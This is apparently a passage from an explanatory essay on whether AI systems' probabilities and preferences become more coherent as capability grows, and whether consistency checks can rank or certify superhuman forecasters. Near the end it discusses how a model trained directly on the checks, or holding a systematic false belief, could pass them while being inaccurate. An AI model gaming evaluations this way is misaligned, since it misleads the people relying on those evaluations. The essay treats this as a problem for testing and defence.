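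The loss is also small. It depends on the square of the gap, so incoherence of 2 percentage points adds only 0.0001 to it. The benefit of removing further contradictions therefore almost disappears well before a system is fully coherent.

### Whether anything removes the losses

A Dutch book causes a loss only if a trader knows all three prices, notices that they conflict, and bets on them. A chatbot that gives the three probabilities to three different users loses no money. Yudkowsky accepts that no sensible bookmaker would buy and sell at the same price, and treats the bets as shorthand for a longer argument about wasting things one wants.

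Someone can also avoid sure losses without settling on a single probability. Suppose a dealer buys tickets that pay $1 if an event happens for 40 cents and sells them for 60 cents, and offers the same prices on tickets that pay $1 if it doesn't. A trader who buys one of each pays $1.20 for a certain $1, and a trader who sells one of each receives 80 cents and must pay out $1. The dealer has no exact probability for the event, but no trader can guarantee a profit at these prices.

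Competitors would quickly exploit some contradictions. If a company used a language model to set prices in a financial market, other traders would look for conflicting prices. Elsewhere, weaknesses can last for years, as they did in the Go program KataGo.

Training is the more general pressure toward coherence, but it usually scores one answer at a time. A language model learns by predicting each next token in a text, and the standard training objective doesn't compare its answers to related questions. A model that gave the true probability for every possible question would be coherent, but real training covers only a tiny fraction of those questions. For example, 1,000 statements form 499,500 pairs, and a model could be asked how likely it is that both statements in a pair are true. Its training might include most of the individual statements but almost none of the pairs.

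Some training even adds contradictions. When Jia and colleagues rewarded a model only for correct final answers, it contradicted its own reasoning more often. Developers can reward consistency directly, as Yuan and colleagues did for forecasts, but they have to choose which relations to enforce, so the resulting consistency does not come from capability alone.

In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) makes the more modest claim about preferences that coherence arguments identify a pressure on advanced systems. A similar pressure plausibly applies to beliefs. Contradictions that noticeably worsen the results a developer measures will probably become rarer, but those that affect only questions nobody asks may remain.

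### The cost of full coherence

Even a system that benefited from every increase in coherence could not become fully coherent in general, because the necessary calculations are too large. Forty yes-or-no statements have about 1.1 trillion possible combinations of true and false. A set of probabilities for such statements is coherent only if a single probability distribution over the logically possible combinations produces every probability in the set. Deciding whether such a distribution exists is called probabilistic satisfiability. The problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

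Coherence also requires certainty about everything that follows logically from what one knows. The definition of π determines its trillion-trillionth decimal digit, so a fully coherent reasoner who knows the definition would be certain whether that digit is 7. A reasoner that cannot do the calculation in time would sensibly assign a 10% probability to the digit being 7.

Garrabrant and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, replaced full coherence with a standard that a computer can meet. They describe a reasoner as a market that prices mathematical statements and revises those prices each day as it proves more theorems. The prices may be incoherent on any given day, but no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits from them over time while risking only a limited amount.

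They gave an algorithm that meets this standard and proved that its prices become coherent in the limit. It also learns to assign about 10% probability to the claim that a distant digit of π has a particular value, if it finds no better pattern. The algorithm is far too slow for practical use, so it shows what a bounded reasoner could aim for rather than what trained models do.

Yudkowsky also says that perfect coherence is usually impossible to compute in complicated problems. If a powerful AI goes in circles because avoiding them is too hard to compute, he says, people won't notice, so the AI will still look coherent to them. This isn't always true of beliefs, because spotting a contradiction can be much easier than finding the right answer. For example, a beginner can see that Leela has rated a position and its mirror image differently.

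The difficulty of computing full coherence doesn't explain simple contradictions. Checking that the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 1 takes one addition, yet GPT-5.1's forecasts typically missed that total by a wide margin. The model may have worked out each forecast separately and never compared them.

### Thornley's objection

Writers on AI safety usually go beyond a claim about beliefs and conclude that advanced systems will act as if they maximize expected utility, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. They say theorems prove that any other agent risks following a dominated strategy, one that leaves it worse off in some way it cares about and better off in none. *There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley, 2023) argues that no theorem proves this.

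He goes through the theorems that people usually cite. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem states that an agent's preferences fit expected utility if and only if they satisfy four axioms, but it is not about dominated strategies. Arbital's encyclopedia page *Coherence theorems* puts such results in a separate class from theorems about dominated strategies. The complete class theorem connects dominated strategies with expected utility, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

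Preferences are complete if, for any two options, the agent prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. Thornley describes someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If this person were exactly indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer the egg. If they still have no preference after the dollar is added, they have a preferential gap.

Such a person might give up the egg and the dollar for the album, then give up the album for the egg alone, losing a dollar for nothing. They can prevent this by never choosing an option worse than one they have already turned down. They would then keep the album at the second step, which goes against none of their preferences. Thornley assumes that the agent knows which trades are coming and can plan ahead. If not, he attributes any loss to its limited knowledge or reasoning, not its preferences.

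In the comments, one critic answered with a short theorem. If an agent has a fixed price for switching between any two possible worlds, and no series of trades can extract money from it, then its preferences cannot be circular. Thornley accepted the proof but replied that it rules out only circular preferences and does not show that the agent maximizes expected utility. The critic agreed that the missing step was completeness, which their theorem assumed, but said that others had already made this objection and that a plain-English summary need not list every assumption.

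Another commenter on *There are no coherence theorems* thought the title was wrong and that Thornley needed a more compelling case against completeness. The disagreement over the title is mostly about what counts as a "coherence theorem", but Thornley is right that avoiding sure losses does not by itself force preferences to be complete.

His objection does much less damage to the argument about beliefs. He accepts that a set of bets can guarantee a loss if an agent's degrees of belief break the rules of probability, but he objects that this places no limits on what the agent wants. But completeness does have a counterpart for beliefs. The dealer with different buying and selling prices has no single probability that could be judged coherent or incoherent.

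Coherence is also harder to test in preferences than in stated probabilities. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* points out that any sequence of actions is compatible with coherent preferences, because the agent might value exactly that sequence most. A finding of coherent preferences therefore means little unless the researchers first restrict what the agent could care about. Stated probabilities of 60% for heads and 70% for tails, by contrast, are incoherent whatever the speaker wants. Harris reports that the philosopher Adam Bales rejects three claims: that advanced AI will avoid exploitation, that avoiding exploitation means maximizing expected utility, and that knowing a system maximizes expected utility would let us predict its behavior.

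### Preferences that become more coherent

The main evidence that coherence grows with capability comes from models' preferences. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested 23 language models on 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They asked each model which of two outcomes it would prefer, allowing only the answers A and B. They presented each pair in both orders and combined the results.

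They then gave each outcome x an average value μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), which allows for inconsistent choices. The probability of choosing x over y is:

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

Φ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a given number. If the values of two outcomes differ by 1 and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the one with the higher value 84% of the time. If values calculated from some of the model's choices also predict its other choices, its preferences resemble a single ranking.

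| Measure | What the researchers checked | Result in more capable models |
|---|---|---|
| Decisiveness | How far choices are from an even split | Higher |
| Circular preferences | Whether x beats y, y beats z, and z beats x | Rarer, below 1% in the largest |
| Fit to a ranking | Whether the values predict other choices | Better |
| Expected utility | Whether a gamble's value equals the average value of its prizes | Smaller errors |
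| Open-ended choices | Whether free answers name the highest-valued option | More often, over 60% in the largest |

The results for circular preferences are striking compared with chance. A model that decided each comparison at random would have circular preferences in 25% of groups of three, because two of the eight possible sets of choices are circular.

Decisiveness, which Mazeika and colleagues treat as a sign of completeness, is harder to interpret. A model that always answers A picks each option half the time once the two orders are combined, so it looks indifferent even though its answer doesn't depend on the options. Part of the rise in decisiveness may therefore come from models responding more to the content of the question. A forced choice also cannot distinguish indifference from a preferential gap. To tell them apart, researchers would have to improve one option slightly and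 see whether the choice changed, as in Thornley's example of the extra dollar.

More coherent preferences don't imply more coherent beliefs. Assigning each outcome a number is enough to rank the outcomes without cycles, but coherent probabilities must also satisfy many relations between statements, such as those for negations, conjunctions and conditional events. A model could rank all 500 outcomes consistently and still give contradictory forecasts of whether they will happen.

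One of the tests does involve the models' beliefs. Mazeika and colleagues compared the value a model assigned to "A Democrat wins the U.S. presidency in 2028" with the average value it assigned to individual candidates, weighted by the model's probability for each. The gap between the two was smaller in models with higher MMLU scores (a correlation of −0.68). But if a model values all the candidates similarly, almost any weights that add up to 1 give nearly the same average, so the test could miss badly wrong or even contradictory probabilities for individual candidates.

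The study also gives little support to the idea that losses drive systems toward coherence, because its data don't show that money pumps or similar penalties shaped the models' preferences. More capable models had more similar preferences, and Mazeika and colleagues suggest this is because their training data overlap. In larger models, the researchers could also predict how much a model valued an outcome from its internal state almost as well as from its choices. Both findings suggest that one learned representation underlies many separate choices, and beliefs could become coherent in the same way.

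### One shared model or many local rules

Beliefs might become coherent without any penalty for contradictions, if the most efficient way to answer many questions accurately is to derive all the answers from one model of the world. For example, 100 cities on a flat map form 4,950 pairs, but 200 coordinates, two per city, are enough to calculate the distance between every pair. Distances calculated this way are automatically consistent, so the direct distance between two cities never exceeds the distance by way of a third.

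The calculated distances would be consistent even if some of the coordinates were wrong. If the map puts a city 50 kilometers too far north, every distance to it is calculated from the same wrong position. A shared model can therefore produce systematic errors that pass every consistency check.

A system could instead learn many local rules, each fairly accurate for its own kind of question. Suppose three cities lie on a straight line, each 100 kilometers from the next. One rule gives 99 kilometers for each of the two short distances, and another gives 202 for the long one. Every estimate is within 1% of the truth, but the long distance comes out 4 kilometers greater than the sum of the two short ones. More accurate rules would make such contradictions smaller without making the system use a single map.

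The two explanations predict similar results when a model is very accurate, so a general rise in consistency doesn't distinguish them. Related questions that a model handles very differently are more informative. In the study of colored blocks, a trained model often failed to name the most common colors in a picture even when it had counted every color correctly, so it evidently did not use the same count to answer both questions. A large model may also combine the two methods, using a shared representation for common subjects and local rules for unusual ones.

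### A test on tables of data

*Do Tabular Foundation Models Agree with Themselves?* (Klötergens, Yalavarthi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether good predictors use a single joint distribution, meaning one set of probabilities for all combinations of the things they predict. The models it studied read a table of examples, then predict one missing value in a new row without further training. Most of them had learned to do this from millions of artificial tables.

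One table lists the chemistry, color and quality rating of wines. The researchers asked a model to predict a wine's rating in two ways. In the first, they removed the color column. In the second, they had the model predict the color, predict the rating for each possible color, and average the results. Suppose the model gives a 70% chance that a wine is white, with a 50% chance of a high rating if it is white and 30% if it is red. The weighted average is 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 44%. If the model gives 60% without the color column, its two answers differ by 16 percentage points.

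This is the marginalization check. The stricter factorization check calculates the probability of every combination of color and rating twice, once by predicting color first and once by predicting rating first, and compares the results. The researchers measured disagreement by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two calculations give to any event. A score of 0.1 means that the largest difference is 10 percentage points.

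All six models failed both checks to some degree on every dataset they were tested on. For categories such as wine color, the average disagreement was often small. TabFM, the most consistent model in these tests, averaged 0.009 on the marginalization check for wine, although its two answers differed by 0.43 for one bottle. For numerical quantities such as house prices, no model averaged below 0.13 on the factorization check for any dataset. To measure the error from their approximations, the researchers ran the same numerical test on a predictor that is coherent by design. It scored at most 0.0015, so the approximations cannot explain the models' scores.

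TabFM was also the highest-ranked of these models on TabArena, a general test of prediction from tables. But on individual datasets, more accurate models were not reliably more consistent. The researchers also excluded rows where a model gave the right answer a probability near 1. On the remaining rows, the models did not contradict themselves more when they gave the right answer a lower probability.

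Klötergens and colleagues also proved that any disagreement implies some inaccuracy, even when nobody knows the right answers. Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave to what happened. If the two orders on the factorization check differ by Δ, their average log loss must exceed the best possible value by at least Δ²/2. A disagreement of 0.13 guarantees an excess of about 0.008, and a disagreement of 0.01 guarantees 0.00005. As with the Brier score, the guaranteed excess falls with the square of the disagreement, so a model can be among the best available and still give inconsistent probabilities.

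Training on related questions was not enough to make one model's answers consistent with each other. The model, TabDPT, was trained to predict each column of real tables from the others, which might have been expected to teach it the relations between columns in both directions. It did relatively well on the marginalization check but was one of the worst at factorization, and it was not measurably more consistent on tables from its training data.

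The checks have a weakness. The researchers remove the color column from the examples as well as from the new row, so the two calculations don't use exactly the same evidence. Even an ideal reasoner that was still learning how color relates to the other columns might then change its prediction. The failures therefore show that the models have not learned the true joint distribution, but they don't show that the models would contradict themselves given identical information.

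TabFM's largest average disagreement on both checks came from a table of almost 54,000 diamonds. Missing evidence should matter less in a table that large, because the remaining columns provide plenty of examples, so the lost column is less likely to explain all of the disagreement. However, the models may not use all the examples efficiently.

The study is good evidence that a model can predict well without a single coherent joint distribution. It is weaker evidence about language models, because they can draw on the same stored knowledge for every question, while a tabular model computes each prediction from the table it receives.

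## What the trends say about superhuman systems

Researchers study consistency partly because they hope to use it on superhuman systems, whose answers people may be unable to grade. The argument for doing so is an extrapolation:

1. Among models whose answers people can grade, the more consistent ones tend to be more accurate.
2. The same will be true of models whose answers people cannot grade.
3. Consistency can therefore rank those models, or certify that their answers are right.

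Paleka and colleagues hypothesize that their results will extend to smarter forecasters and to events further in the future, but they warn that the few forecasters they tested may not be representative of later ones.

### How AI forecasters compare with the best people

In forecasting, AI systems are now close to the best humans. The site Metaculus runs tournaments in which a team of its professional forecasters competes with a team of leading bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bot team's average score in each comparison. A score of 0 means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

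| Tournament | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The professionals' lead in summer 2026 could easily be due to chance (p = 0.94). The spring result was also uncertain, with Metaculus giving a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37, based on 99 questions. Individual humans did better than the team scores suggest, since four of the ten professionals beat every bot in the summer.

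In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. The human forecasts date from 2024, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment that becomes less reliable with time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that those superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although people forecast better in teams. The objection is sound, though Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the question because it provides superforecasters' predictions to clients.

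AI systems also took first, second and fifth place in the Metaculus Cup that ended in September 2026, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. A month earlier, Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) described such tournament results as closer to exhibitions than to strict head-to-head tests. Its author, who works with an AI forecasting company, added that AI forecasters still sometimes misapply probability.

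These results suggest rough parity between AI and humans on short-term questions. Even a far superhuman forecaster could be graded on next month's election by comparing its forecast with the result. But forecasts are hard to grade when the event is decades away or when they depend on a condition that never occurs. Any extrapolation of forecasting accuracy therefore has to go from short-term questions to long-term ones, as well as from weaker models to stronger ones. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a 2026 blog post, treats AI accuracy on both conditional and long-term questions as unresolved.

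### What has to stay the same

The correlation between consistency and accuracy will carry over to stronger models only if its cause is still present in them. In 2024, the conditional check tracked accuracy best, but a simple misunderstanding by the models may have produced part of that result. Astral Codex Ten reports that, about a year before its post, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, apparently because they did not fully grasp the concept.

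A model that gives event A a 50% chance and A and B together a 30% chance should give B a 60% chance if A happens. If it confuses "B if A happens" with "both happen", it will answer 30% again and fail the check, because 0.5 × 0.3 is 15%, not 30%. Weak models that make this mistake would probably forecast badly too. Once every model understands the question, this link between the check and accuracy will disappear. Nobody has tested how much of the 2024 correlation this mistake explains.

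Copying market prices could create another temporary correlation. Dominus (2026) analysed the ForecastBench questions that come from prediction markets and found that no forecaster had reliably beaten the price it was given. Good Judgment notes that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. A forecaster that copies prices will be fairly accurate, and it will be fairly consistent because traders can profit by removing contradictions between related markets. Neither advantage would extend to questions without a market. The models in the 2024 study did not look anything up, so copying cannot explain the correlations found there, but it could distort a repeat of the study with current systems.

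Stronger models also have to make errors that are no more systematic than those of weaker models. There are already signs that their errors may be more systematic, since more accurate models are more likely to agree with each other when both are wrong. Forecasts about AI show how widely an error can be shared. According to Astral Codex Ten, the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026, they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of mathematics' famous unsolved Millennium Problems that year.

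Some experts see these misses as one large correlated failure of a kind even good forecasters sometimes have. Whatever the cause, consistency checks would not have caught the misses. A forecaster that expects slow progress can assign a probability of 5% to at least one solution, 95% to none and 1% to two or more without contradicting itself.

People must also be able to confirm that the questions in a check are related in the way the check assumes. Faulty checks matter more as models improve. Suppose 30 of 3,000 groups of questions are faulty and make even a perfect forecaster appear to contradict itself. If a model really contradicts itself on 10% of the other groups, about 9% of its apparent contradictions are false alarms, but if it does so on only 0.5% of them, about two-thirds are. Fluri and colleagues checked their automatically written paraphrases by hand but acknowledge that they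 may have missed some that changed the meaning.

Finally, developers must not train models on the checks. A program with no information about the world could pass all ten checks used by Paleka and colleagues by treating every basic event as an independent coin toss. It would give 50% to each event, 25% to two events both happening, 75% to at least one of them happening, and 50% to event B given event A. Its Brier score on single events would be no better than guessing.

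Paleka and colleagues expect that a forecaster will need a consistent model of the world to pass a varied set of checks, but this program only needs to recognize the logical form of each question. A different check could catch it. A team that wins the World Cup must have survived the group stage, so the probability that it does both should equal the probability that it wins. The program would give 25% to the first and 50% to the second. Paleka and colleagues suggest a similar defense, where an adversary writes new checks that it expects the model to fail.

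### Finding errors, ranking systems and certifying answers

Testing for contradictions can reveal errors without extrapolating from the trends. If the relation being tested is sound, a contradiction proves that a system has made a mistake, however capable it is. Fluri and colleagues tested bail decisions this way, where people may disagree about the right answer. They gave GPT-3.5-turbo the records of 1,560 suspects, then changed the number of previous crimes or the seriousness of the latest charge. In 78 cases, the model refused bail but granted it when the same suspect's record was made worse.

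A relation can stop being sound if forecasts influence events. Suppose many people trust a system's forecast of whether a bank will fail. If it publishes a 5% chance, customers leave their money in the bank and the true chance is 5%, but if it publishes 90%, they withdraw it and the true chance is 90%. Two copies of the system could give these answers to two wordings of the question, and either forecast would be accurate if published. Fluri and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not handle such cases. The problem will grow if people rely on AI forecasts for important decisions.

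Using consistency to rank systems requires its correlation with accuracy to stay stable, while using it to certify an individual answer requires most wrong answers to be inconsistent. Two systems can have the same consistency score and very different accuracy. In an invented example, two systems estimate the ages of 1,000 archaeological samples. Researchers ask each system whether a sample is more than 10,000 years old and, separately, whether it is 10,000 years old or less. The system passes the check on that sample if it answers yes to exactly one question.

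| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Samples with both answers right | 975 | 695 |
| Samples with both answers wrong | 15 | 295 |
| Samples with one answer right | 10 | 10 |
| Checks passed | 99% | 99% |
| Accuracy over 2,000 answers | 98% | 70% |

System B always makes the same error when it converts its measurements into ages, so it dates every sample 2,000 years too young. It therefore gives two wrong answers about almost every sample that is really between 10,000 and 12,000 years old. The check cannot show that System A is better. It also provides almost no evidence about individual answers. By the Bayes calculation, passing the check raises the chance that System B's answer is right only from 70% to 70.2%.

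More questions of the same kind would not expose System B's mistake. If researchers asked whether a sample was more than 11,000 or 12,000 years old, System B would use the same wrong age and remain consistent. They could expose the mistake with a sample of known age, such as wood whose growth rings they can count. Related questions that people can still answer are especially valuable because they test whether a system's beliefs are accurate as well as consistent.

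Differences between tasks can also make a ranking misleading. GPT-3.5-turbo contradicted itself much less often on bail decisions than on forecasts. Fluri and colleagues suggest this is because each bail case contained only a few facts, so the model could apply a simple rule. A model can apply such a rule consistently even if the rule is legally wrong.

### When every system scores near 100%

Even if consistency and accuracy remained related in exactly the same way, their correlation would weaken once all systems had nearly perfect consistency scores. The differences in consistency would shrink, while the differences in accuracy that consistency does not explain would remain. If the relation is a straight line and the scatter around it does not change, the new correlation is:

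r′ = r × u / √(1 − r² + r² × u²)

Here r is the original correlation, and u is the new standard deviation of consistency scores divided by the old one. The table applies the formula to two correlations from the 2024 forecasting study, 0.92 for the conditional check on questions from forecasting sites and 0.66 for all checks on news questions.

| Original correlation | Half the spread | One-fifth of the spread | One-tenth of the spread |
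|---|---|---|---|
| 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| 0.66 | 0.40 | 0.17 | 0.09 |

Small differences are also hard to measure. If one system passes 99% of checks in the long run and another passes 99.5%, they will fail an average of 3 and 1.5 checks out of 300, a difference that chance could easily reverse. With 3,000 independent checks, the averages rise to 30 and 15, which is barely enough to tell the systems apart.

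Harder checks can spread the scores out again. GPT-4 improved only slightly on Bayes' rule, the most complex forecasting check that Fluri and colleagues used, and they take this as a sign that more complicated checks could keep revealing failures as models improve. Contradictions may eventually become so rare that only a targeted search can find them, as already happens with the largest errors in chess engines.

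### Three thousand checks for 2028

Paleka and colleagues built a set of consistency checks for questions whose answers would not be known for more than three years. They had a language model write questions about events before or during 2028, as if the date were October 1, 2024. One was whether Switzerland would hold a referendum on joining the European Union before January 1, 2028. After removing unsuitable questions, they combined the remaining 900 into 3,000 groups, 300 for each of their ten checks.

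They ran only one forecaster on the set, a version of GPT-4o that wrote out its reasoning. By the arbitrage metric, it failed 66% of the conditional checks, 49% of the negation checks and 7% of the consequence checks, which require an event to be at least as likely as anything that implies it. Later models can be compared with these figures, but results from one forecaster cannot show whether more consistent forecasters are also more accurate.

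Paleka and colleagues call consistency on this set the best available proxy for comparing language models' long-term forecasting ability, though they add that many caveats apply. That claim relies on extrapolation, because their correlations come from questions that resolved within months. A model can be good at predicting next month's news but poor at predicting events three years away.

The question set will be more useful once the answers are known. If researchers save forecasts from many models now, they can compare each model's consistency with its Brier score in 2028. All the models would need the same information. For example, one question is whether Australia's economy will grow by at least 3% a year for three consecutive years before 2028. Recent growth figures may already rule this out, so a model with access to them would have an advantage over GPT-4o, which had to predict the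 answer in 2024.

Accidentally training a model on these questions would damage this benchmark less than an ordinary one, because the dataset contains no outcomes to memorize. Deliberately training for consistency is a greater risk, so the researchers suggest keeping some questions secret in a future version.

### Tests that researchers could run now

Researchers could test the extrapolation before 2028. They could fit the relation between consistency and accuracy on older models, use it to predict the Brier scores of newer ones, and compare the predictions with the actual scores. The predictions should also be more accurate than ones based simply on each model's release date or score on a general knowledge test. If they are not, consistency adds nothing to what people already know about which models are more capable.

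The 2024 questions would not work for this, because newer models may have learned the outcomes during training. Older models would have to answer new questions, and every model would have to be given recent news. Metaculus already does something similar. In spring 2026, it ranked 65 of its own bots, which all used the same prompt. Most were ranked on about 300 questions. Adding related questions would make it possible to score each bot's consistency.

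With 65 independent forecasters, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.66 would run from about 0.50 to 0.78, compared with 0.20 to 0.88 with 14. The real interval would be wider because some of the bots use versions of the same model.

The test would be more convincing if researchers published a ranking of forecasters by consistency before any questions resolved, then compared it with accuracy afterward. This could be quick on ForecastBench, because the Forecasting Research Institute publishes preliminary accuracy rankings about ten days after most submissions and adds systems to the main leaderboard after 50 days. Researchers would also have to choose the checks and the scoring formula in advance. The correlations for individual checks varied so widely in 2024 that anyone who chose the check after seeing the results could make consistency look either useless or excellent as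 a predictor of accuracy.

Another test would use a domain where the correct answers are known but hidden from the evaluators. They would rank several systems by consistency alone, then learn how accurate each one was. Chess would allow this with superhuman systems, because computers have worked out the correct result of every position with seven or fewer pieces, except those where castling is possible. Evaluators could rank engines by how often they contradict themselves on rotated boards, then compare that ranking with the engines' error rates.

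A strategy game could similarly test conditional forecasts. Astral Codex Ten reports that the Forecasting Research Institute is using Freeciv, a game in which players build civilizations. Researchers can replay a saved game many times, with or without changing one detail, to measure how often an event follows a particular condition. In the real world, they see only one outcome, and the condition often never occurs.

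Such a test should include systems meant to mislead the evaluators. Researchers could train one model directly on the checks and give another a false belief that affects many of its answers, like the wrong ages in the archaeological example. If the evaluators ranked these models above more accurate ones, consistency would not be a safe way to choose between systems whose training they had not seen.
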